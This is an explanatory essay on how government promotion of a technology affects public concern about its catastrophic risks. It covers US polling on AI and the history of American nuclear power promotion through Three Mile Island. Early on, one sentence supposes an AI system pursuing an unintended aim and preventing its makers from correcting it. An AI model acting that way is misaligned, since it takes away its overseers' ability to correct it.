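# How state promotion of technology shapes public perception of AI catastrophic risk

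## State promotion, AI catastrophic risk and how public opinion is measured

State promotion is the money, law, publicity and naming a government uses to try to win support for a technology it sponsors. Governments promoted nuclear power this way from the 1950s, genetically modified crops and nanotechnology later, and artificial intelligence (AI) in the 2020s. All of these technologies came with warnings of severe harm, some better founded than others. The officials who wanted a technology to succeed were often the ones the public relied on to judge its dangers. For AI, the question is whether government praise leads people to take the technology's worst possible effects less seriously than they should, or eventually turns them against it.

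Governments most commonly promote technology with money. In 2000 President Bill Clinton proposed a National Nanotechnology Initiative with about half a billion dollars for its first year. Liability law attracts less notice. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what American reactor owners would owe the victims of an accident. Exhibitions reach the wider public, and hundreds of thousands of people visited the "Atoms for Peace" show that the US government helped to stage in Tokyo in 1955. Governments also work through schools. In 2010 Japanese ministries issued readers assuring pupils that nuclear plants could withstand large earthquakes and tsunamis. Renaming an institution costs almost nothing and can shift attention, as when Britain turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute in 2025. Governments can also control information. After a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957,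 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the full inquiry report, which reached the public only in 1988.

Much state promotion comes with official optimism, meaning public statements by a government that stress a technology's benefits and play down its dangers. The best-known extreme example is Japan's "safety myth" (*anzen shinwa*), the official belief that a severe reactor accident could not happen there. Official optimism is hardest to resist where one body has a double mandate to promote a technology and regulate its safety. It can also spread through elite cues, which are signals from political leaders that followers use to form opinions on unfamiliar issues.

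### A risk without a record

AI catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. People could cause such a catastrophe by misusing AI, for instance by using an AI model to help design a pathogen. An AI system could also cause one itself if it pursued an aim its makers did not intend and kept them from correcting it.

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate its frequency by counting, as an insurer does with car crashes. People judging the risk of a reactor meltdown in 1955 had much the same problem. Experimental reactors had suffered accidents, including one at Chalk River in Canada in 1952, but no large power station had melted down near a city. Engineers could calculate how much radioactive material a core held and model how the wind might carry it, but their estimates of how often the cooling would fail rested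 largely on judgement. Judgements about AI rest on tests of what present models can do, smaller incidents, and arguments about how more capable systems would behave. Informed people weigh these differently, so the evidence supports a range of estimates rather than a single number. Anyone who claims that the public is too calm therefore has to show that its concern is too low even for the lowest of these estimates.

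### Four outcomes

Complacency is concern or precaution that is lower than the available evidence warrants. Checking for it requires a record of what people knew at the time, including estimates that officials kept to themselves, and a record of what the public believed and what precautions the authorities took, such as evacuation plans and inspections. A later disaster does not prove complacency, because a risk that people rightly judged to be small will sometimes come about anyway. Years without a disaster do not rule it out either. If a government hides a frightening estimate, citizens who stay calm are reasoning sensibly from what they know, but their concern is still lower than the existing evidence warrants. This counts as complacency, though the government is at fault.

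Backlash is a lasting public turn against a technology or its sponsors, and it shows in polls, votes, protest or law. Opposition that persists for years or stops projects counts as backlash, but one unfavorable poll in the month after an accident does not.

Promotion can also end in warranted reassurance, where concern is low or falling and the evidence justifies this, or in lasting indifference, where most people never form a view.

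Low concern in a poll does not by itself prove that people are complacent, because they may instead be indifferent or have good reason to feel reassured. Distinguishing these explanations requires independent evidence about the risk and a measure of whether people have heard of the subject. Lack of awareness is no longer a reason to assume that Americans are indifferent to AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of US adults, found that only 24 percent had heard little or nothing about AI by mid-2026.

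### Agreement and salience

Polls that ask people whether they share a particular worry measure agreement. They don't measure salience, which is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much it affects a person's decisions. Levels of agreement and salience are very different for AI.

In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Gallup asks an open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). Its running table of replies, *Most Important Problem*, has no separate category for AI, and the nearest category, the advancement of computers and technology, gets 1 percent.

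The open question tends to understate worry about AI, since an issue that everyone ranks fifth would score zero, and a person who fears losing work to AI may answer "jobs". The prompted question tends to overstate it. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, pointed out that the word "concerned" is ambiguous when applied to human extinction. A respondent may mean that extinction is likely, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that the thought of it makes them anxious.

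An April 2023 survey for the research group Rethink Priorities put separate questions about AI to 2,444 US adults. In daily life, 72 percent worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all. Nine percent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22 percent within fifty. When respondents had to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4 percent chose AI and 42 percent chose nuclear war. These figures may well have changed since 2023, but a poll can still find a large share of people "concerned" about extinction even when they worry very little about AI in daily life.

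Respondents show more concern about AI when a survey gives them a list of concerns than when it uses open questions. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports a Chapman University survey in which Americans feared what AI might do to politics or the economy more than they feared climate change or cyberterrorism. Answers also depend on whose harm the question is about. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 70 percent of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30 percent of employed adults were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found a smaller gap, with 40 percent seeing generative AI as very or extremely risky for society and 32 percent seeing it as that risky for the average American.

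Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, separate what people think about AI from how they feel about it and how they act, and note that the great majority of survey questions on AI cover only what people think. Annenberg's two surveys of 2026 show that these do not always change together. Between the first, in February and March, and the second, in June and July, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent. The share expecting AI to affect the country badly went from 42 to 39 percent, a change within the margin of error, so asking only the general question would have missed the rise in opposition.

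### Five surveys of the same public

In November 2026, Roser compared five American surveys for the data site Our World in Data. All five used probability samples, in which the pollster selects people at random instead of letting volunteers sign up. The sampling method can greatly affect the results. An opt-in poll found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, it found 3 percent.

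The five pollsters asked different questions. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), respondents said whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a survey, conducted with Bentley University, on whether AI does more harm than good, with "equal" as an option. Annenberg asked about AI's impact on the United States over ten years and also offered "equal". Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, without a middle answer. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports whether the 2,545 adults in the 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll thought AI was good or bad for society, and its results also show no middle group.

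| Survey, 2026 | Sample | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | 3,488 | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | 3,270 | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 1,320 | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | 1,397 | 55% | none | 34% |
| ABC News, October | 2,545 | 57% | none | 42% |

(The remainder gave no opinion or no answer.)

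More people are negative than positive in every row, and that finding seems reliable, but the size of the gap varies widely. Negative views outnumber positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's figures and by about four to three in the ABC News figures, and a minister or a campaigner could quote either ratio in good faith.

Most of the difference seems to come from the middle answer. Between 9 and 18 percent of respondents were positive when a middle answer was offered, compared with 34 and 42 percent when it was not. The negative share varies less, from 39 to 52 percent with a middle answer and from 55 to 57 percent without. Many people who choose "equal" therefore probably lean mildly in AI's favour when pressed. This is a rough comparison of different questions asked in different months, and confirming it would require a single survey that offered the middle answer to a random half of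 its sample. Some people do have mixed feelings, however. Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement separately and found that 80 percent were concerned about AI and 35 percent were excited, so at least 15 percent were both.

Poll results also depend on how the pollster describes AI. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked registered voters about "programs like ChatGPT", and 41 percent said they were good for America while 40 percent said bad. In early 2023 Monmouth University described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and 9 percent expected more good than harm. When Elsey and Moss asked about good and harm some two months later, the figure was 48 percent. They could not fully explain the gap but suspected that Monmouth's description made respondents think of hostile machines. Just Capital (2026) is also an outlier. It reports that 70 percent of the public expect AI to be a net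 positive for society within five years, up from 58 percent the previous autumn. That is far from the results of five probability surveys. The five-year horizon may explain some of the difference but probably not all of it, and the result deserves little weight until someone explains the rest.

Polls differ on trends as well as levels. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of respondents giving a negative answer rose by 11 points in Quinnipiac's polls and 8 in Gallup's, but by only 2 in Pew's. Comparing one pollster's figure from before a campaign with another's from after it would therefore not show whether the campaign changed opinion.

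### Why a change after a campaign need not be its effect

Even a perfect survey, repeated with identical wording, can show only that opinion changed, not whether state promotion changed it. Promotion usually coincides with other influences, such as accidents, press coverage and companies' own publicity, and general trust in government rises and falls for reasons unrelated to technology. Causation may also run in the opposite direction. A government that sees support falling has a reason to start a campaign, and heavy promotion would then coincide with low support that it did not cause.

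Pew's surveys show how hard it is to tell whether state promotion changes opinion about AI. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023 on the same question. Between those surveys, ChatGPT came into wide use and technology leaders signed a widely reported open letter calling for a pause in AI research. The share then stayed between 50 and 52 percent through June 2026, although an administration that strongly promotes AI took office in January 2025. The promotion may have had no effect, or it may equally have calmed some people while fears about jobs alarmed others.

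Some evidence suggests that steady overall figures hide shifts within the parties. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats held similar views of AI companies in 2024 but differed widely two years later. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a similar shift in confidence that the government can regulate AI. The White House had changed parties in between, so these answers may reflect feelings about the president as much as beliefs about AI. However, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos found that 49 percent trusted neither party to handle AI, the highest such figure among thirteen issues, which leaves many people without an obvious leader to follow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes company leaders calling for a slowdown while the president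 argued against one, which by then made the causes of public opinion even harder to separate.

Researchers can partly separate the effect of state promotion from other influences. They can interview the same people twice, as Annenberg did with 1,241 of its respondents, so that a change in opinion can't come from a different mix of people in the second sample, though other events in the months between could still have caused it. They can also compare countries or regions where promotion differed, but such places usually differ in other ways too. Experiments isolate the effect of a message best because they randomly assign who reads the official reassurance. Psychologists have used them to test ideas such as the trust asymmetry (trust in those who manage a risk is lost more easily than it is gained) and the affect heuristic (people judge risk and benefit from one overall feeling, so praising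 the benefits lowers the perceived risk). But an experiment usually lasts minutes, while a state campaign can last decades, so evidence of long-term effects has to come from historical cases.

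## Nuclear power in the United States, 1953 to 1979

The American government promoted nuclear power for 25 years before a commercial plant had a major accident. Historians have since read the files of the agency in charge and can compare what officials told the public with what those officials knew at the time.

### From Candor to Atoms for Peace

The campaign grew out of Project Candor, a series of speeches and broadcasts that President Dwight Eisenhower's staff were working on in the summer of 1953 to warn Americans about the dangers of the Cold War. The planners thought that Americans did not fully understand Soviet power or the dangers of atomic war, according to the Eisenhower Foundation's *Operation Candor Plan to Educate Americans About the Soviet Threat*. *Drafting the Speech that Would Initiate Operation Candor* recounts that Eisenhower disliked the drafts of the opening speech because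 they revealed too much or too little, and because they were dull and too "gloomy".

In August Eisenhower suggested a more hopeful theme to Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). He proposed that countries create an international pool of nuclear material for peaceful use. C. D. Jackson, the adviser in charge of the speech, later credited Eisenhower with the idea in a letter summarised in the Eisenhower Foundation's *C. D. Jackson Explains the Origins and Development*. Eisenhower presented the idea to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, in the speech that newspapers soon called "Atoms for Peace". He kept some of the warning, saying that atomic weapons would spread to more countries and that devastating surprise attacks would become possible, then described the future of nuclear power in glowing terms.

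Historians disagree about the motive for the "Atoms for Peace" speech. Song (2023), in *'Atoms for Peace' Was Never All That Peaceful*, treats it as cover for a growing arsenal, and quotes a Pentagon official who expected in 1953 that people would accept the bomb "far more readily" if atomic energy also had constructive uses. Distillations' *Atoms for Peace* (2014) describes a mixture of propaganda and real alarm about the arms race. The second reading fits the record better, because the government followed through on the speech. Within a year Congress changed the law to let the United States share reactor technology, and the government went on to train foreign scientists and declassify a great deal of research.

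At home, officials planned the publicity in detail. A working draft of February 1954 proposed to enlist radio, television, film makers, schools, unions, churches, businesses and farm leaders, according to the Eisenhower Foundation's *Operations Coordinating Board Develops a Strategy to Promote Eisenhower’s Atoms for Peace*. The AEC sent an exhibition on tour in a bus. William Laurence of the New York Times, whom both the newspaper and the government had earlier paid to write about the bomb, now wrote about the atom's uses in medicine, farming and industry, according to the historian Jacob Darwin Hamblin in Nautilus' *The Disneyfication of Atomic Power*. The campaign also went abroad, most strikingly to Japan.

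Walt Disney's television film *Our Friend the Atom* (1957) retold the Arabian Nights story of a fisherman who lets a genie out of a bottle. The genie threatens to kill the fisherman but, once tamed, grants three wishes, which in Disney's version are power, food and health, and peace. Businesses could buy prints of the film to give to schools. On screen, Disney presented the submarine Nautilus as the first example of the atom's useful power, without mentioning that it was a warship. The film encouraged audiences to picture a destructive atom in bombs and a helpful one in power stations, and neither picture included a serious reactor accident.

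The campaign's most famous phrase came from Strauss, the AEC chairman, who told a meeting of science writers in 1954 that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". Defenders of the industry have long replied that he meant fusion, which the AEC was then researching in secret, and not the fission that powers reactors. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), examined the dispute in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* and found nothing in Strauss's papers to support the fusion reading. The speech dealt with fission throughout. When radio reporters asked Strauss about power from "atomic piles" a few days later, he repeated the prediction and said the day might be close at hand. A year later, when he could finally discuss fusion, he called it a very long-range prospect.

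Wellock adds that Strauss had told the science writers that the predictions were personal, since a government body should not make them. His optimism therefore did not represent the AEC's own view of costs, but listeners understandably missed the distinction because he was its chairman. The power industry disowned the phrase, and the president of one utility called it a myth because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill.

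### One agency with two duties

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the AEC the double mandate of promoting and regulating the industry, while the agency continued to make nuclear weapons. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, an official history for the NRC, Walker and Wellock (2010) judge that these duties proved incompatible in a single agency. Many AEC officials worried more about too much regulation than too little. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great hazard was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

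The AEC acknowledged that accidents were possible. Its safety advisers told Congress in 1956 that calling the hazard acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment", and in 1967 a senior regulator testified that nobody could be certain that a large release of radioactivity would never happen. In this respect, American official optimism was milder than the Japanese safety myth. But the AEC was much less open about its own experts' specific doubts.

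In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build the Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, a design that makes more nuclear fuel than it burns, and engineers had much less experience with it than with water-cooled reactors. The AEC's outside safety committee concluded that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. Strauss told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction. When the governor of Michigan asked for the safety committee's report, the AEC refused. In August the commissioners approved a conditional permit by three votes to one. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said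 that waiting might delay a very important programme.

### What a worst accident would do

Companies hesitated to build reactors without insurance. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, more than any other American industry could get, but a serious accident might cost far more. In 1957, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated the possible damage in WASH-740, a report for the AEC. They assumed that a reactor of 500 thermal megawatts, about 30 miles from a city, released half of its radioactive fission products in unfavourable weather. In the worst case, they calculated 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. The experts they consulted thought such an accident extremely unlikely, with guesses ranging from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year.

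Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that August. The government added $500 million of coverage to the insurers' $60 million, and the total capped what victims could claim, although Congress could vote more. That total was 8 percent of the worst property damage estimated in WASH-740. Senator Clinton Anderson had picked the $500 million rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a "blank check". General Electric had told Congress that it would stop work on a plant near Chicago if the law failed. The law offered the public some protection, but Walker and Wellock regard the motive behind it as largely promotional.

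The figures the AEC published in WASH-740 did not produce an outcry. Even the residents who fought proposed plants in New York City and California in the early 1960s rarely mentioned them, according to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992). Officials still feared what would happen if they published a newer estimate.

The Atomic Energy Commission needed an update to its 1957 accident study in 1964, because the Price-Anderson Act was due for renewal. Some at the commission expected the update to be more reassuring, since engineers had added safety systems and gained experience. But reactors had also grown, and a larger core holds more radioactive material. Brookhaven's team modelled a plant of 1,000 electrical megawatts, at least five times the output of the plant in the 1957 study. They assumed that the core melted, every safety system failed, and a large hole opened in the containment building,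 which is meant to hold in radioactivity. One estimate reached 45,000 deaths. Radioactivity could spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania, and damage could reach $17 billion.

These assumptions were extreme, and AEC staff fairly complained that damage figures meant little without a probability. Brookhaven's scientists declined to supply one because they did not have the data, so the AEC asked a company, the Planning Research Corporation, to estimate it. Because American reactors of all types had by then run for a combined 1,500 years without a catastrophe, the company concluded with 95 percent confidence that the chance of one was at most 1 in 500 per reactor per year.

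That limit comes from a standard calculation for events that have never happened. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 1,500 reactor-years is (1 − *p*)^1500, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1 in 500. The clean record would be surprising if *p* were higher, but it is consistent with any lower value. The company's experts thought the true risk was smaller, perhaps as low as one in a billion. The record was therefore consistent with a risk two million times greater than their lowest estimate.

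The AEC had created a dilemma for itself. If its scientists assumed that the safety systems would work, the estimated damage would be so small that the industry would hardly need Price-Anderson, but if they assumed failure, opponents of nuclear power would have a damage figure to quote. Clifford Beck, who led the work for the AEC, proposed releasing a short summary without damage figures, followed some months later by a detailed technical report. The draft summary said that damage would be no less than estimated in 1957 and "conceivably" substantially greater. Walker calls this understated to the point of being misleading. Industry representatives wanted the AEC to disclose even less.

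In June 1965 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent Congress a short letter to much the same effect, with no casualty estimate. Congress renewed the law that year. The AEC never issued the update and later denied that it existed. It released the drafts only in 1973, when critics threatened to sue.

Officials were more complacent than citizens. The figure of 45,000 deaths was a worst-case estimate, so it did not show that reactors were too dangerous to build. But officials had no evidence that a serious accident would do little harm, and they had not measured how likely one was. Their confidence was therefore unjustified, and they concealed this from people who lived near the plants.

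### Critics inside the system

Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, many of them several times larger than any then running. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 percent, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent. Its experts realised that a molten core in a large reactor might break through the containment building, which they had until then treated as the last barrier. Public safety now depended on preventing a meltdown, and therefore on the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core with water if a pipe breaks.

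Nobody had tested an emergency cooling system at full scale. In late 1970 and early 1971 engineers in Idaho ran small tests on an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of the water flowed out through the break that had caused the leak. The result showed that engineers could not yet predict what would happen in a real reactor, though the model differed from one in too many ways to prove that the cooling would fail. The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, and in June 1971 rushed out interim rules that it hoped would settle the matter.

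News of the tests leaked, and the AEC had to hold public hearings, which began in early 1972 and took 135 days. Its own experts disagreed with it there. Philip Rittenhouse, an engineer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, testified that he had doubts about the interim rules and named colleagues who shared his doubts. Before the interim rules came out, two AEC reviewers, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had advised against relying on the available calculations. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, later recalled that Chet Holifield, a powerful congressman, had suggested that anyone worried about reactor safety should perhaps leave nuclear energy. Weinberg lost the directorship in 1973. The final rules kept most of the interim ones but lowered the permitted temperature of the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

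The dispute with John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin was more about the radiation that the rules allowed plants to release in normal operation than about accidents. Both worked at Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that the AEC funded. In 1969 they estimated that if every American received the permitted average dose, there would be 17,000 extra cancers a year. They later raised the figure to 32,000, and Gofman called the standards "legalized murder".

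Most radiation specialists sided with the AEC. Gofman and Tamplin had extrapolated from high doses to low ones, and the whole country could not receive the doses allowed at a plant's fence. Most plants in 1968 released less than 3 percent of the permitted radioactivity in liquids and less than 1 percent in gases. But this also meant the limits were far looser than they needed to be, and in 1971 the AEC proposed targets about 100 times stricter. By then the quarrel had become personal. Tamplin lost most of his research staff and Gofman lost research funding. Both called it retaliation, which the AEC denied.

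The critics had overstated the actual harm, but they were right that the rule was weak. Because the AEC had defended the old limits so firmly, its concession won over few of them. James Schlesinger, who became chairman in 1971, told the industry that the AEC would act as a referee and no longer fight the industry's political battles. Congress went further in 1974 and split the agency, giving research and promotion to one new body and safety to the NRC. The reform had support both from people who wanted fewer reactors and from people who wanted more. Critics had long compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, and President Richard Nixon wanted faster licensing after the Arab oil embargo.

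### Calculating the odds

In 1972, the AEC commissioned a study to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident, which Brookhaven had declined to do. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study. The NRC inherited it from the AEC and published the final version, WASH-1400, in October 1975.

Since no large reactor had melted down, Rasmussen's team estimated the probability of a meltdown from events that engineers had seen. They began with a mishap such as a burst pipe and drew an "event tree", which branches at each safety system depending on whether it works or fails. They multiplied the frequency of the mishap by the chance of each failure along a branch to get the frequency of the outcome at its end. For example, if a pipe bursts once in 10,000 years and the emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts, both will happen about once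 in a million years. To estimate the chance that a whole system fails, the team used "fault trees", which trace a failure back to the broken valves, power cuts and human errors that could produce it. They then modelled how much radioactivity would escape, where the wind would carry it and how many people it would reach.

Multiplying failure probabilities works only if the failures are independent. If a plant has two pumps that each fail once in 100 attempts, and nothing links them, both will fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if a fire disables both once in every 1,000 attempts, they will fail together about ten times as often. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cables, which nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. Analysts can include only the shared causes they think of in their estimates.

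WASH-1400 put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year and predicted that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. The executive summary, the part most people read, compared the danger from 100 reactors with other hazards and estimated that a reactor accident was about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people or more. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022), Wellock said that officials had gone from asking the public to trust the experts to asking it to trust the numbers.

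After critics attacked the study, the NRC asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The panel reported in September 1978 that the method was sound and an advance on earlier ones. It also found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its results, partly because of thin data, questionable statistics and the difficulty of accounting for failures that share a cause. The panel could not tell whether the estimated risk was too high or too low. It criticized the summary more strongly, saying that it described the study poorly, did not convey the full consequences of an accident, and that people had used it to argue that reactors were safe.

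In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the overall risk estimate reliable. It did not reject the whole study, though critics sometimes treat the statement that way. The body of WASH-1400 contained a valuable warning that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks on which regulators had concentrated. Lewis's panel had urged the NRC to act on this warning, but it received far less attention than the comparison with meteorites.

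### Three Mile Island

About ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the instrument readings were confusing and the operators cut the flow to a trickle. About half of the core melted.

There were 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor, but the containment building held and fewer than 20 curies escaped. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident. At the time, nobody on site knew that the release would be so small. Engineers feared for some days that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, and about 144,000 people left the area.

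President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. In its October 1979 report, the commission blamed people and organisations more than equipment. It wrote that years of operation without known harm to the public had turned a belief that plants were safe enough into a conviction, and that this explained why many steps that could have prevented the accident had not been taken. It wanted the industry and its regulator to assume instead that nuclear power is by nature potentially dangerous. The commission also saw traces of the AEC's old promotional outlook in the NRC, five years after Congress had separated promotion from regulation.

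There is good evidence for this diagnosis of complacency. The regulator already had reports of similar malfunctions at other plants in its files, but nobody had collected them and passed on the lesson. Emergency plans were poor, and the NRC did not require a plan for evacuating everyone within ten miles until after the accident. According to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, an NRC manager told the Washington Post that the staff had never even heard the words "crisis management".

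The probability estimate may also have been too low, though this is harder to judge because there was only one accident. American power reactors had run for roughly 450 years in total by 1979. At the estimated rate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a meltdown by then was about 2 percent, so the accident is a reason to suspect that the estimate was too optimistic. The accident was consistent, however, with the estimate that a meltdown would usually harm few people.

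### Public opinion and the accident that few noticed

Pollsters asked about nuclear power only occasionally in the 1950s, but the answers were highly favourable. Support was still strong in the mid-1970s. Seven states voted in 1976 on measures to restrict nuclear power, and all seven rejected them. In polls by CBS News and the New York Times, approval of building more plants fell from 69 percent in July 1977 to 46 percent in April 1979, days after the accident at Three Mile Island, and to 34 percent in 1986, after the explosion at Chernobyl. Another poll in May 1986, with a different question, found 78 percent opposed to new plants. Even after 1979, however, most people did not want to close existing plants.

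A backlash against nuclear power had developed in the United States by the 1980s, but it came late. For more than two decades, officials were optimistic about the technology and the public broadly supported it. The first partial meltdown at an American commercial reactor did almost nothing to change that.

That accident happened on 5 October 1966 at Fermi, the breeder reactor near Detroit that the AEC had approved against its advisers' doubts. A loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted. Gamson and Modigliani (1989), in *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power*, asked why it had attracted so little notice when Three Mile Island dominated the news for weeks. They studied television news, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns, and sorted the coverage into "packages", meaning sets of ideas and images used to make sense of an issue. In 1966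 there was in effect only one package for nuclear power, in which it represented progress. People associated nuclear danger with bombs. Journalists therefore had no ready story in which a reactor accident was a sign of something larger, and no established opponents to call for comment. By 1979 they had several such stories, including that the technology was out of control and that its managers were accountable to nobody.

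The accidents themselves explain part of the difference more simply. No radioactivity threatened Detroit and nobody fled, whereas in Pennsylvania the governor advised pregnant women and small children to leave. Gamson and Modigliani's account is more persuasive for the months after the Fermi accident, when reporters had time to ask what might have happened and few did. It also suggests that the promotion of the 1950s may have worked by keeping the subject of a meltdown from coming up, without changing anyone's estimate of the risk.

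### Did secrecy backfire?

Spencer Weart, a historian of nuclear fear, argues that the government's secretive, "Father knows best" manner eventually turned people against it. At the National Academies workshop, Weart traced this reaction to the late 1950s, when fallout from the AEC's weapons tests drifted over populated areas and the agency lost the trust of much of the public. M. V. Ramana, a physicist on the same panel, put more weight on overselling and thought overconfidence had also led to poor safety work.

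The order of events supports Weart's argument about fallout. The AEC had allowed companies to dump low-level radioactive waste at sea for more than a decade, but citizens began to protest only after the fallout debate. The first widespread objections to power plants followed in the early 1960s. The chronology does not show whether people objected to the secrecy or simply to the radiation. Even if the AEC had been fully candid, it would still have had to tell parents that milk contained radioactive material.

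The secrets about reactors came out too late to have started the opposition. Protesters had stopped plants in New York City and at Bodega Bay in California by 1964, before Brookhaven had finished its update. The public did not see the update until 1973. Disclosure did make the AEC's position worse. Walker concludes that the AEC "sabotaged its own credibility" by putting the industry's growth ahead of safety questions, and the leaked cooling tests are the clearest example.

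Fear of the bomb alone does not fully explain why support for nuclear power fell, because that fear was already intense in the 1950s, when support was at its height. It may explain why fear of reactors grew so strong once people stopped distinguishing nuclear power from nuclear weapons, but not why they stopped when they did.

Environmentalism fits the dates better. In the late 1960s critics attacked the AEC for refusing to regulate the hot water that nuclear plants poured into rivers and lakes, and many environmentalists who had welcomed nuclear power as an alternative to coal turned against it. The AEC said openly that it had no legal power to regulate heat. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the commission had made "a mockery" of the new environmental law. Meanwhile, the Vietnam War had damaged trust in government generally. One student who heard a radiation expert debate a critic of the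 AEC thought the expert sounded good but could not be believed, because "He works for the government."

Cost explains the fate of the industry better than the change in public opinion does. *Climate Change Denial and Public Relations* (Almiron and Xifra, 2020), a book critical of the industry, reports that electricity from Shippingport, the first full-scale American plant, cost ten times as much as conventional power. Utilities placed their last orders of the period in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident cannot have caused the initial halt in orders.

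*Nuclear Cognition*, from the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, argues instead that most Americans rarely think about nuclear power, and that their support for it rises and falls mainly with how scarce they think energy is. This inattention would help explain why support in the 1950s was wide but shallow. Scarcity does not explain why support for new reactors collapsed in 1979, when the revolution in Iran was driving up the price of oil.

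These causes are compatible, and fallout, environmentalism and distrust all damaged the AEC within about fifteen years. Secrecy probably deepened the backlash without starting it. The best evidence that the AEC could have been more open without serious harm is WASH-740, which it published in 1957 with an estimate of 3,400 deaths from a reactor accident. Ten years later, utilities were ordering more reactors than ever. The officials who withheld the larger estimate in 1965 had reason to be afraid, because the public had become more suspicious and two plants had been cancelled as a result. But their decision only delayed disclosure until 1973, when the public trusted the AEC far less.

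## Nuclear power in Japan and France

Japan and France have little oil or gas of their own, and both governments turned to nuclear power on a large scale after the oil shock of 1973. By 2010 Japan had 54 reactors, which supplied more than a quarter of its electricity, and France had 58, which supplied about three quarters. In each country a small circle of officials, utilities and engineers ran the programme and assured the public that it was safe. In March 2011 three reactors melted down at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and for about a decade more Japanese opposed nuclear power than supported it. France has had no accident on that scale, and its programme continued after both Chernobyl and Fukushima.

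### The exhibitions of 1955 and 1956

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5. Millions of Japanese signed petitions against nuclear weapons. American officials feared the incident would ruin the new Atoms for Peace campaign in Japan and looked for local partners who could help save it.

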